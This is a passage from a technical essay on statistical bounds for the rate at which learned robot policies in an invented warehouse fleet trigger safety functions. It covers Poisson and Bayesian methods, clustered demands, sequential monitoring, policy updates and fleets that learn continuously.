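The supervisors' 25 takeovers and the estimated 10% of missed demands both raise the bound.

| What the count includes | Count | Estimate per 1,000 hours | Upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged policy demands | 60 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| The same plus all 25 takeovers | 85 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| The same, divided by 0.9 for missed demands | | 9.4 | 11.3 |

The third row is slightly too high, because dividing by 0.9 also scales up the takeovers, which the scanner could not have missed. The uncertainty in the 0.9 estimate is a larger problem, since the camera review is consistent with a missed share of up to about 22%. Dividing 10.2 by 0.78 instead gives about 13 per 1,000 hours.

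That figure combines two upper limits, either of which could be too low. The chance of this is 5% for the bound on the count and 2.5% for the 22%, which is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The chance that at least one is too low is at most 7.5%, so the operator can claim at least 92.5% confidence in the 13. This confidence level assumes that the reviewers were as likely to find a missed demand as a logged one.

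Ten times the hours at the same rates would reduce the 11.3 only to 10.0, because most of the difference between the raw 6.0 and 11.3 comes from takeovers and missed demands, not from chance.

The scanner's upper bound, calculated from all 480 demands regardless of what caused them, is 52 demands per 1,000 hours, compared with an estimate of 48. The bound again does not include an allowance for missed demands.

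### A log without a single demand

With no demands, the formula becomes very simple. The probability of an empty log is e^(−rT), which equals 5% when rT is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. The upper bound is therefore

3.0 / T

Statisticians know this as the rule of three. For 90% confidence the numerator is 2.3, and for 99% it is 4.6.

The invented fleet's force limit caused no stops in 10,000 hours, so the upper bound on its demand rate is 0.3 per 1,000 hours. At 5,840 motion hours a year, that is about 1.75 demands per robot per year, which is above the low-demand limit of one. If the true rate were exactly one demand per robot per year, the fleet would still have an 18% chance of a month without a stop.

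The rule also assumes that the force limit works, so the operator needs a recent test of it before reading anything into the zero.

### How many hours to plan for

Rearranging the same formula gives the operating time needed to support a claim. The table lists how long the fleet must run to show, with 95% confidence, that the demand rate is at most one a year, for each number of demands observed. It assumes that a year is 8,760 motion hours and that the fleet moves for 320 hours a day.

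| Demands in the log | Robot-years | Motion hours | Days for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 26,200 | 82 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 41,600 | 130 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 55,200 | 172 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 67,900 | 212 |

A claim of at most one demand per 8,760 motion hours also holds for robots that move round the clock. If the operator only wants to claim at most one demand per calendar year for robots that move 16 hours a day, a year is 5,840 motion hours, and the claim takes 17,500 motion hours, or 55 days, with no demands observed. The force limit's 10,000 hours are too few for either claim.

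The shortest plan is also the easiest to fail. If the true rate is one demand every two years, half the limit, a fleet that runs for 3.0 robot-years has only a 22% chance of finishing without a demand. If the operator plans from the start for 7.8 robot-years and allows up to three demands, the chance of success rises to 46%. At one demand every ten years, the two plans succeed 74% and 99% of the time. An operator who expects the true rate to be only a little below the limit should therefore choose a longer plan before the count begins.

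Demonstrating safety from operating experience is often considered hopeless, largely because of work on self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would take existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years. The arithmetic is the same as for the warehouse, but deaths are extremely rare per mile, whereas demands on a safety function may occur every few weeks or months, so a fleet of 20 robots can collect the evidence for a claim about demands in a season.

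When demands are frequent, the operator usually wants a precise estimate of their rate rather than proof that it is below some limit. The precision then depends on the number of demands, not the hours of operation.

| Demands counted | Upper bound as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1.4 |
| 85 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1.1 |

Bringing the bound within 20% of the estimate takes about 85 demands. At 6.0 per 1,000 hours, the invented fleet would log that many policy demands in about 14,200 motion hours, or 44 days. Getting within 10% would take about 300 demands and five months, by which time the operator may well have replaced the policy.

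### Demands that come in clusters

A demand rate that differs between shifts does not by itself invalidate the bound. If quiet night shifts and crowded day shifts each produce demands independently, the monthly total still has a Poisson distribution, and 7.4 is a valid bound on the average rate over the hours worked. The separate bounds are 16.9 per 1,000 hours for the crowded shifts and 2.0 for the quiet ones.

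The bound fails when one cause produces several demands. A pallet left in an aisle one evening may bring five robots too close to the same worker, and a week of stocktaking may crowd one part of the site. The counting rule counts these demands separately because they involve different robots or moments, but they aren't independent, so the count varies more from month to month than the Poisson model predicts.

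An operator can check for this by dividing the log into equal blocks, such as days, and comparing the variance of the daily counts with their mean. Under the Poisson model the two are about equal. With 31 days, the ratio would seldom exceed 1.5 by chance. The blocks have to be longer than the clusters, or each cluster spreads over several blocks and the ratio comes out too low.

If D is the ratio of variance to mean, an approximate upper bound is

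(k + 1.645 √(Dk)) / T

For the fleet's 60 demands, a ratio of 1 gives an upper bound of 7.3 per 1,000 hours, close to the exact 7.4. A ratio of 3 gives 8.2.

Even 8.2 may be a little low. If demands always came in groups of three, the log would show a ratio of 3, and the 60 demands would carry only as much information as 20 independent events. The exact upper bound for 20 observed groups is 29.1 groups, which at three demands per group gives 8.7 demands per 1,000 hours.

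Clustering matters most when the log is empty, because there are no counts from which to estimate D. If force-limit stops came in threes, say because a badly packed shelf jammed three robots in a row, the rule of three would apply to the number of groups. The bound on stops would be 0.9 per 1,000 hours instead of 0.3, and the operator couldn't tell this from the log.

### The worst robot in the fleet

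Pooling 20 robots gives an upper bound on their average rate. A single robot's rate may exceed that bound, for example if its camera is loose or its route passes the canteen. If one robot caused nine policy demands in its 500 hours, three times the average, its own upper bound would be 31 per 1,000 hours, more than four times the fleet's.

Some of that difference may be chance. If all 20 robots had the same true rate, at least one would have seven or more demands in about half of all months, so a robot with seven is unremarkable. At least one would have nine or more in about 7% of months, so a count that high is reason enough to inspect the robot but does not prove a fault.

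Picking out the worst robot after seeing the counts is also a problem, because about one of 20 separate bounds at 95% confidence can be expected to be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 20 at once, the operator can calculate each at 99.75%. The bound for the robot with nine demands then rises from 31 to 42 per 1,000 hours.

If one robot has no demands in a 500-hour month, that is only weak evidence that its demand rate is low. The upper bound on its rate is 6.0 per 1,000 hours, the same as the fleet's estimated average. If every robot had that average rate, about one in twenty would still have no demands in a given month.

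### Looking at the count more than once

The exact bound holds if the operator decides when to stop counting without regard to the count, for example at the end of a calendar month. If the operator instead stops after a number of demands chosen in advance, the formula has 2k degrees of freedom instead of 2(k + 1), because the last demand ends the record. For 60 demands in 10,000 hours, this lowers the upper bound from 7.4 to 7.3 demands per 1,000 hours.

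The stated confidence level no longer holds if someone picks a convenient moment to stop counting. The crudest version is to report only a quiet spell. In the invented fleet, policy demands arrive every 167 motion hours on average, but the longest of 60 such gaps would typically be about 780 hours. A manager who reported only that gap could use the rule of three to claim an upper bound of 3.8 demands per 1,000 hours, well below the fleet's estimate of 6.0.

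An operator can make a less obvious version of the same mistake when using the planning table. Suppose an operator plans to run 3.0 robot-years without a demand, but one occurs. The operator then extends the run to 4.7 robot-years, hoping for no more demands, and if necessary to 6.3 and then 7.8. If the true rate is exactly one a year, each row on its own has a 5% chance of supporting the claim. The chance that at least one of the four rows does so is about 11%, and an operator who kept extending the run indefinitely would be certain to pass eventually.

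*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the general rule that an analyst can't keep recalculating an ordinary confidence interval and then draw a conclusion at a time that depends on the data. The analyst can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. This allows the analyst to look at any time and stop for any reason.

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, constructed such a sequence for events such as customer support calls. To test a candidate value L for the expected number of events so far, they compare how well L explains the record with how well a whole range of multiples of L explains it, averaged with fixed weights. For n events, and with the simplest choice of weights, the comparison comes to

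M = n! e^L / (1 + L)^(n + 1)

If L is correct, M behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. It starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst discards every L for which M exceeds 20, and the values that remain form the interval.

For 60 demands, these values run from 38.3 to 88.6, or 3.8 to 8.9 per 1,000 hours. This interval is two-sided, so it should be compared with the ordinary two-sided interval of 4.6 to 7.7, not the one-sided bound of 7.4. Allowing the analyst to look at the data at any time therefore raises the upper end by about 15%. Other weights would give a slightly different interval, but the analyst has to fix them before seeing the data.

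The penalty is larger when there are no demands. Setting M to 20 with n = 0 gives the same equation as the ordinary upper bound for one demand, so the 3.0 in the rule of three becomes 4.7. The force limit's bound rises from 0.30 to 0.47 per 1,000 hours. To show at most one demand a year, the fleet would need 4.7 robot-years without a demand instead of 3.0, or 130 days instead of 82. The larger bound may still be worth accepting for an operator whose dashboard displays the count every morning.

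Lindon and Kallus also allow the rate to vary over time, and the interval then covers the average rate so far. The method therefore works even if the rate differs between day and night shifts. It still assumes that separate stretches of time are independent, so clustered activations invalidate it, as they do the ordinary bound.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the demand rate before seeing the log, and updates it with the logged data. This gives a direct statement such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 7.4 per 1,000 hours", but the analyst must defend the prior.

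For Poisson counts, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Roughly speaking, the prior then carries as much weight as an earlier log with a demands in b hours. After k demands in T hours, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with parameters a + k and b + T, and the 95% bound is

χ²(0.95; 2(a + k)) / (2(b + T))

NUREG/CR-6823, a handbook on parameter estimation from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers this method and the Jeffreys prior, which analysts use when they have no earlier information. For a Poisson rate, the Jeffreys prior has a = 1/2 and b = 0. It gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the demand rate or the mean time between demands. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 instead gives a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, and the formula matches the classical bound exactly.

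With 60 demands, the choice between the flat and Jeffreys priors hardly matters, since both give an upper bound of 7.4 per 1,000 hours. With no demands, the flat prior gives 0.30 per 1,000 hours and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.19, which is more than a third lower.

Evidence from earlier operation can justify lowering the upper bound. If a pilot at a similar site, under the same policy version, had logged 12 policy demands in 3,000 hours, the analyst could set a to 12 and b to 3,000. The fleet's bound would drop from 7.4 to 6.7. This assumes that the two sites have the same rate, so the analyst has to argue that they do.

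A prior chosen for convenience is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer guesses that the force limit acts about once in 10,000 hours and expresses this as a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 10,000. The bound falls from 0.30 to 0.15 per 1,000 hours, exactly as if the fleet had run for another 10,000 hours without a demand. But the engineer had only a rough guess at the average, and the choice of formula determined the rest of the distribution.

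Zhao and colleagues object to the extra assumptions that a complete prior brings into ordinary Bayesian practice. These assumptions may do no harm when there is plenty of data, but the conclusion is very sensitive to them when there are few or no failures.

### The worst prior that fits limited beliefs

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. In their main example, these are a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal g, and a lower bound on the failure rate, for instance because hardware sometimes breaks. Infinitely many priors fit such beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make, that the failure rate is at most some limit b.

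If there have been no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the whole probability θ at the goal itself, the least favourable rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a failing system is hardest to expose. Written for a rate per hour, the confidence in the claim after T failure-free hours is

θ e^(−gT) / (θ e^(−gT) + (1 − θ) e^(−bT))

For 95% confidence, the time required is

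T = ln(19 (1 − θ) / θ) / (b − g)

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineering goal is a death rate one hundredth of that. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. Under the conservative method, an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars met the goal would need 69 million, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. The conservative method can therefore require less driving than the classical one. According to the formula, the two require the same mileage when the assessor's prior confidence is about one half.

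Zhao and colleagues also give a less demanding example, which is closer to the warehouse case. The claim is at most one failure per 1,000 miles, and the goal is one per 10,000. With 90% prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim, and they put the classical requirement at two to three times as many. In an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the example is meant for vehicles that inspect offshore rigs.

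To apply the method to the invented fleet's force limit, suppose the operator wants to claim at most one demand in 8,760 hours and the developers aimed for a tenth of that rate.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Demand-free hours needed | Confidence after the fleet's 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,300 | 96% |
| 50% | 28,700 | 74% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 24% |

An operator with 90% prior confidence could make the claim today, although the classical method requires 26,200 hours. The claim then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues would derive such a figure from verification and the record of similar systems. They hold a strong belief about the cars because the cars have simple safety channels without machine learning, which engineers can check. The demand rate on the force limit depends on how hard the learned policy pushes, which engineers can't verify in that way.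 Ninety per cent seems hard to defend without extensive bench tests or a good record from similar policies.

These beliefs can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the fleet runs without incident, because the worst prior puts all its favourable probability at the goal itself. To claim a lower rate, the assessor would need a further prior belief about rates below the goal.

A single failure greatly changes the calculation. Supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. After a failure, the worst-case prior puts that 90% probability at the lowest death rate considered possible, because a nearly perfect car is least likely to have caused a death. In Zhao and colleagues' example, that rate is one death in a million billion miles.

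The result therefore depends heavily on a floor that few people could estimate. If the force limit acted once and the operator had 90% prior confidence, a floor of one demand per billion hours would require about 108,600 hours of fleet motion to support the claim of one demand in 8,760 hours. A floor of one per ten million hours would require 68,200. The classical method requires 41,600 and doesn't use a floor.

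The worst-case prior also depends on which quantity the assessor wants. An operator who wants the expected demand rate rather than a bound has to search for the worst-case prior again. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the prior from one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic.

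## Policy updates and other changes in the rate

The bounds calculated so far for the invented fleet apply only to version A of its policy. Suppose the operator retrains the policy and runs the new version, B, on all 20 robots. After 2,000 motion hours, a little over six days, the log contains 6 policy demands. That gives an estimated rate of 3.0 per 1,000 hours (half of version A's 6.0), with an exact upper bound of 5.9.

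A retrained policy is a new source of demands, even if the cameras and task stay the same. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, and engineers usually can't tell from the changed weights which behaviours they affect. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining of a self-driving car's learned component as a possible change in the failure rate. Such retraining alters the probability of both the failures that a safety subsystem will catch and those it won't.

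### New kinds of demand

Suppose version B keeps farther from people than version A when driving forwards, but has learned to reverse out of blocked aisles, which version A never did. Two of version B's 6 demands happened while a robot was reversing. Version B ran for a sixth of the 12,000 hours, so if the two versions caused such demands at the same rate, the chance that both demands fell in version B's hours would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. Two demands can therefore be fair evidence of a new hazard, though the evidence is weaker if the analyst noticed the pattern only after looking through many possible ones.

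New kinds of demand also make old evidence about the scanner less relevant. Hundreds of successful stops for objects ahead of the robot show little about how well the scanner detects objects behind it.

The share of demands that the scanner misses may also change. In the earlier example, the scanner missed every demand involving an overhanging load (8% of the total) and 1% of the rest. If version B halves the ordinary demands but causes as many involving overhanging loads as before, the logged rate falls by half, while the true rate falls by only 46%. The missed share rises from 9% to 16%. An operator who still used the old share to correct the log would overstate the improvement.

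To notice such shifts, the operator needs the policy version and the circumstances in every log entry. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such a log for a self-driving car's safety monitor. Each entry records a decision, the software version and the driving conditions, and the assessor uses only entries from one version in one narrow set of conditions. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log without the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail.

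### Testing whether version B is better

The apparent halving could be chance. An exact conditional test holds the total fixed at the 66 demands recorded under both versions. If the two rates were equal, each demand would have a 1 in 6 chance of falling in version B's hours. Version B's count would then follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 11, and the probability of 6 or fewer demands would be 0.061.

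This is the one-sided p-value, and it is above the usual 5% threshold, so the operator can't yet claim that version B has a lower rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to version B if the two versions were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

Version B's upper bound of 5.9 is slightly below version A's estimate of 6.0, but this doesn't establish that version B's rate is lower, because version A's estimate, based on 60 demands, is also uncertain. If version A's rate were known to be exactly 6.0, the probability of 6 or fewer demands in 2,000 hours would be only 4.6%, but the conditional test allows for the uncertainty in both counts.

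The same binomial calculation gives limits for the ratio of the two rates. Version B's rate is at least 0.2 times and at most 1.04 times version A's, with 95% confidence in each limit separately. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a very large improvement to a slight deterioration.

Six days is too short for this comparison. With 60 demands under version A, version B would need 5 or fewer in 2,000 hours to pass the test. If version B's true rate were exactly 3.0 per 1,000 hours, it would have about a 45% chance of passing. A planned period of 5,000 hours, or 16 days, would raise that chance to over 80%. As with any planned count, the operator should fix the length beforehand.

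### Other reasons for a change

A small p-value would show that the rate differed between two periods, but not that the new policy caused the difference, because other things may have changed at about the same time.

The simplest explanation for version B's lower rate is a different mix of shifts. If only 20% of version B's hours were crowded, compared with 40% of version A's, then version A's rates for quiet and crowded shifts (1.0 and 13.5 per 1,000 hours) would give about 7 demands in the same 2,000 hours. Version B's 6 demands would then not be evidence of improvement. The operator should compare the versions within each kind of shift.

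Sites and hardware also change over time. Brakes wear, cameras work loose, and stock fills an aisle that used to be clear. These changes are usually gradual and may affect only one robot or one part of the building, whereas an update changes every robot that receives it on the same day. A new scanner setting can also change the rate suddenly, which is one reason to avoid changing the settings and the policy together.

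People adapt to robots as well. Workers may keep clear of an unfamiliar robot, then walk closer once they trust it to stop. After an update, a robot that used to pass on the left may pass on the right, and workers will misjudge it until they get used to the change. The activation rate in the first week under a new version may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in the third month.

Encounter records can help identify this effect. Version A had 5.0 demands involving people per 1,000 encounters. If version B had 5 such demands in 1,000 encounters, its rate per encounter would be the same, and the hourly rate would have fallen mostly because there were fewer encounters. Workers may have kept away, or the policy may have chosen emptier routes. The operator would have to compare the routes before crediting the policy with the fall.

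Running both versions at once would better separate the effect of the update from that of other changes. If four robots ran version B for a month while sixteen ran version A, version B would still accumulate 2,000 hours, but both versions would run with the same shifts, dust and staff. Swapping the versions between robots halfway through would reduce the effect of a bad camera on one robot. However, workers might adapt to the mixture of versions rather than to either one.

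This arrangement also exposes fewer people if version B turns out to be worse. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a staged roll-out for new systems such as self-driving cars, in which safe operation on a small scale supports the confidence needed to operate on a larger one.

### Keeping, discarding or discounting the old data

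Two versions may be similar enough for the old record to be useful, but each way of using it requires a different assumption.

Discarding version A's data is the simplest choice. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) supports it for learned components, on the grounds that engineers can't explain the models well enough to justify carrying evidence from one version to the next. But the operator then has to start collecting data again after every update. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the record of older systems to assess new mechanical ones, but that this is harder for software.

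Pooling treats the two versions as one. The invented fleet then has 66 demands in 12,000 hours, which gives an estimate of 5.5 per 1,000 hours and an upper bound of 6.8. Pooling requires the two versions to have equal rates, and the conditional test hasn't shown that they do, since a p-value above 5% only means that the test didn't detect a difference.

The pooled estimate of 5.5 obscures the apparent improvement because version A accounts for five sixths of the hours. Pooling could also obscure a deterioration. If version B had caused 20 demands instead of 6, its estimated rate would be 10.0 per 1,000 hours, but the pooled estimate would be 6.7, with an upper bound of 8.0. The operator would then report an upper bound below the estimated rate of the policy now running on the robots.

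A power prior is a compromise between pooling and discarding. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1, which for Poisson counts amounts to multiplying both the old demands and the old hours by w. With a flat prior before either version, the upper bound for version B is

χ²(0.95; 2(60w + 6 + 1)) / (2(10,000w + 2,000))

At w = 0.1, version A contributes 6 demands in 1,000 hours, and the bound is 6.5 per 1,000 hours. The table compares the choices for the 6 demands in the log and for a worse case of 20 demands.

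| Use of version A's data | Premise | Bound with 6 demands | Bound with 20 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard (w = 0) | The old record is irrelevant | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Discount (w = 0.1) | Ten old hours are worth one new hour | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Discount (w = 0.5) | Two old hours are worth one new hour | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Pool (w = 1) | Both versions have the same rate | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Old data pull the estimate towards version A's rate, which is cautious when version B seems better and dangerous when it seems worse. At w = 0.5, the bound for 20 demands is below 10.0, the estimate from version B's data alone.

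There is no obvious way to choose w. A weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that the versions are 10% alike, and an engineer would find it hard to justify choosing 0.1 over 0.3. The analyst should at least choose w before seeing version B's log. Discarding the old data seems the safest default for the invented fleet, since it logs 10,000 new hours in only a month.

### When neither version has had a failure

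Zhao and colleagues extend their conservative Bayesian inference to two versions, for cases where neither has failed. The assessor states a probability θ that version A meets an engineering goal g, and a probability φ that version B is no worse than version A. The claim being assessed is that version B's failure rate is at most b.

The worst prior divides its probability among three cases:

- Both versions are exactly at the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1.
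- Both versions are just above the limit b, with probability 1 − θ.
- Version A is almost perfect and version B is just above the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

Written for rates per hour, and with the failure rate of an almost perfect version set to zero, the confidence in the claim is

M e^(−g(T_A + T_B)) / [M e^(−g(T_A + T_B)) + (1 − θ) e^(−b(T_A + T_B)) + (1 − φ) e^(−b T_B)]

where M is θ + φ − 1, and T_A and T_B are the failure-free times of the two versions. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the method gives no confidence in the claim at all.

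In their example, the claim is that cars running version B cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. As in the single-version example, the assessor was 90% confident that version A met the engineering goal, and version A has since driven the 69 million death-free miles that its own claim required. The table shows how much farther version B must drive without a death. It also includes the formula's results for the invented fleet's force limit, with the same claim and goal as before and 90% prior confidence.

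| Confidence that version B is no worse | Further miles for the cars | Further hours for the force limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million | 30 |
| 0.8 | 170 million | 19,000 |

When φ is 1, the assessor can count version A's miles as if version B had driven them. A 1% doubt requires 19 million more miles. For the force limit, the same doubt requires only about 30 more hours, because version A had already run for 10,000 hours, more than the 7,300 its own claim required.

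The last row looks paradoxical. Supporting the claim took 69 million miles for version A but takes 170 million for version B, even though version A has a clean record and version B is probably no worse. An assessor might well prefer to ignore version A's record and assess version B from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues reply that throwing away knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They also point out that the 69 million depended on a 90% belief that version A met the goal. The assessor believes only that version B is probably no worse than version A.

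If the assessor is 90% confident in version A and 80% confident that version B is no worse, the probability that both beliefs are true could be as low as 70%. Under the formula, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence in version B and no miles from version A would need 194 million miles. Version A's record therefore reduces the requirement by only about 20 million miles.

A longer clean record for version A can increase the number of miles that version B must drive. As the record grows, the case in which version A is almost perfect becomes more plausible than the case in which it merely meets the goal, and in the almost perfect case version B is above the limit. At φ = 0.8, the formula requires at least about 160 million miles from version B, and this minimum occurs when version A has driven about 360 million. Beyond that point, each further clean mile by version A raises the requirement.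 This happens because the formula minimises confidence over all permitted priors. An assessor with good reason to think the two rates are close could rule out such an extreme prior by stating that belief.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) extended the approach in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) added a separate belief, absent from the 2020 theorem, about the failure rate after the change. They studied an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that summer driving is no worse.

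For Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raised the confidence in their claim from 0.844 to about 0.899. About 120 more summer scenarios would have had the same effect, so the winter ones carried a weight comparable to 0.12 in a power prior. The benefit levelled off as the winter record grew. They leave software updates to future work, where φ will probably be harder to justify because assessors can use weather statistics to compare seasons but have no such statistics for two sets of network weights.

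These results require failure-free evidence for both versions, so the operator can't use them to combine 60 policy demands with 6. The results suit functions that rarely act, such as the force limit.

### Trends, sudden changes and growth models

The rate may also change while one version is running. If it is constant, the demands should be spread evenly over the hours at risk, apart from chance variation. The Laplace trend test compares the average time of the demands with the midpoint of the record. For n demands in T hours at a constant rate, the average time has an expected value of T/2 and a standard deviation of T / √(12n).

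For version A's 60 demands, this means an average of 5,000 hours with a standard deviation of 373. An average of 4,200 hours would be 2.1 standard deviations early, which happens by chance less than 2% of the time. The operator would then have reason to believe the rate fell during the month, perhaps because workers learned to keep out of the way, though the test can't identify the cause. The test may also miss a rate that rose in the middle of the month and then fell back.

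Change-point detection suits sudden changes better. An analyst looking back over a log can compare the rates before and after every possible date and choose the date where they differ most. Because this involves many comparisons, the threshold for declaring a change has to be stricter than for a date fixed in advance, such as the day of an update.

For a fleet in operation, the analyst can keep a running score instead. To watch for a doubling from 6.0 to 12.0 demands per 1,000 hours, the analyst adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each demand and subtracts 0.006 for each hour. The score never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes 4. In the invented fleet, a doubling would trigger the alarm after four or five days on average, while a steady rate would cause a false alarm every few months. These figures are approximate because the starting rate of 6.0 is an estimate.

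Reliability growth models predict future rates by fitting a curve to past failures and extending it. Engineers developed them for software whose failures become rarer as programmers find and fix faults. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted several such models to 51 months of Waymo's reported disengagements, events in which control passes from the car to the human driver. They compared each model's earlier forecasts with what happened next and used the errors to correct later forecasts, rather than trusting any one model. They concluded that the method could be valuable for planning road tests.

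A year later, they argued at greater length that such forecasts can't show whether a car is safe, partly because disengagements are an unreliable measure of danger. A nervous driver may take over unnecessarily, while a dangerous moment that neither car nor driver recognises goes unrecorded if it ends harmlessly. As the car improves, drivers may pay less attention or trust it more, so disengagements can fall without a matching gain in safety. A company judged on its disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them even if that doesn't make the car safer.

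This objection applies less to activation logs, because a scanner responds to a preset condition rather than to how nervous a supervisor feels. Missed demands and takeovers still affect the logs.

Their other objection also applies to activation logs. The rate can fall over many updates even if some of them make the policy worse, and the rate that matters is the one after the latest update. If that update made the policy much worse, the forecast would still follow the old curve until new failures arrived. For the invented fleet, the fall from 6.0 to 3.0 is no basis for predicting 1.5 under version C.

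Recent robot experiments show that retraining can make a policy worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that trains a shared policy on robots' own successful attempts, favouring those that resemble situations in which other attempts failed. With 96 robots, success at packing a phone into its box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. With only eight robots, the policy ended with a lower success rate than it started with, both on that task and on assembling a stool. In another test with 16 robots, phone packing succeeded 64.2% of the time when the method no longer favoured relevant attempts. These figures are success rates, not demand rates.

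Zhao and colleagues accept that a growth model's forecast could supply the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian calculation, provided that someone had cleaned the data and checked that the model's high-confidence predictions were usually right. Relying on the trend itself would require a sound argument that every update makes the system more reliable, and they describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

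### Fleets that learn while they work

Some fleets now update their policies so often that no one can measure a rate for each version. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea and did other tasks. A central computer trained the policy on the robots' attempts and on human corrections, and sent out a new version every 50 training steps. Each robot loaded the latest version between episodes. A four-hour run produced about 60 robot-hours of data, and the final policy averaged 95% success.

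If such a run took 5,000 training steps, it would produce 100 versions with an average of 0.6 robot-hours each. If a version had no demands in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be 5 per hour, which is too high to be useful for a fleet whose demands arise every few hundred hours. The operator replaces each version long before anyone can measure its demand rate.

It can also be difficult to tell which policy version caused a demand. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots doing the same task may run different versions at the same time. Servers calculate the robots' movements and label each reply with the policy version, robot, episode and step, so an operator with these records can assign every hour to the right version. But if the server switches policies while a robot is approaching a worker, one version may have set the speed and another may have failed to brake. The counting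 rule would need to cover such cases, for example by assigning the demand to the version in control when the worker came into view and marking it as mixed.

An operator can still bound the average rate over a period, weighted by the hours each version ran. The 96 robots trained for nearly seven hours in one day, or at most 660 robot-hours. If a warehouse fleet ran that long without a policy demand, the upper bound on its average rate would be 4.5 per 1,000 hours. This holds even if the rate changed during the day, as long as the demands were independent. But the bound applies to a mixture of policies, most of which no longer exist, and not to the version that starts work the next morning.

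To make a claim about future versions, the operator would have to bound how often the update procedure (the training method, data, tests and release rules) produces a version with a high demand rate. For example, the operator might claim that no more than 5% of releases have a demand rate above 12.0 per 1,000 hours, twice that of version A. If releases were independent draws from a fixed procedure, 59 releases in a row with rates at or below 12.0 would support this claim with 95% confidence, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05.

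When a fleet learns quickly, there is far too little time to establish that each release is acceptable. A trial of about 1,500 hours with at most 11 demands would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 12.0, and a release as good as version A would have about a four-in-five chance of passing. Fifty-nine such trials would take the invented fleet about nine months, even if every release passed.

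The independence assumption is also doubtful. Each policy learns from data that its predecessors collected, so one bad version can affect the next several. The procedure may also change whenever engineers adjust the training, and the count of releases would then have to start again.

Tests before release could replace some of these hours. Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated testing in simulators, libraries of tests that every new version must pass, and safety constraints on the learning. A warehouse operator could replay past close approaches and reject any version that brakes later than the current one. Replay covers only the situations in the library, so a version that has learned to reverse out of aisles could pass every test and still cause a new kind of demand on the safety functions.

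The operator could also let the fleet learn continuously but release new versions less often. In the invented fleet, a daily release gives each version 320 motion hours and, at version A's rate, only about two policy demands. A monthly release gives 10,000 hours and 60 demands, enough for the upper bound of 7.4. However, the robots would spend up to a month running an older policy while a possibly better one was unreleased.

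## What a bounded demand rate can support

An operator who has put an upper bound on the demand rate usually wants to know how often a robot will do something dangerous without the safety function stopping it. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

1. Demands on the safety function arise at a rate of at most D.
2. Future operation will resemble the logged operation.
3. The safety function fails on at most a share PFD of the demands.

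If all three hold, the hazard frequency is at most D × PFD. This is the rate of unanswered demands, which is higher than the injury rate because most missed approaches probably end without contact. The product is an approximation suited to infrequent demands.

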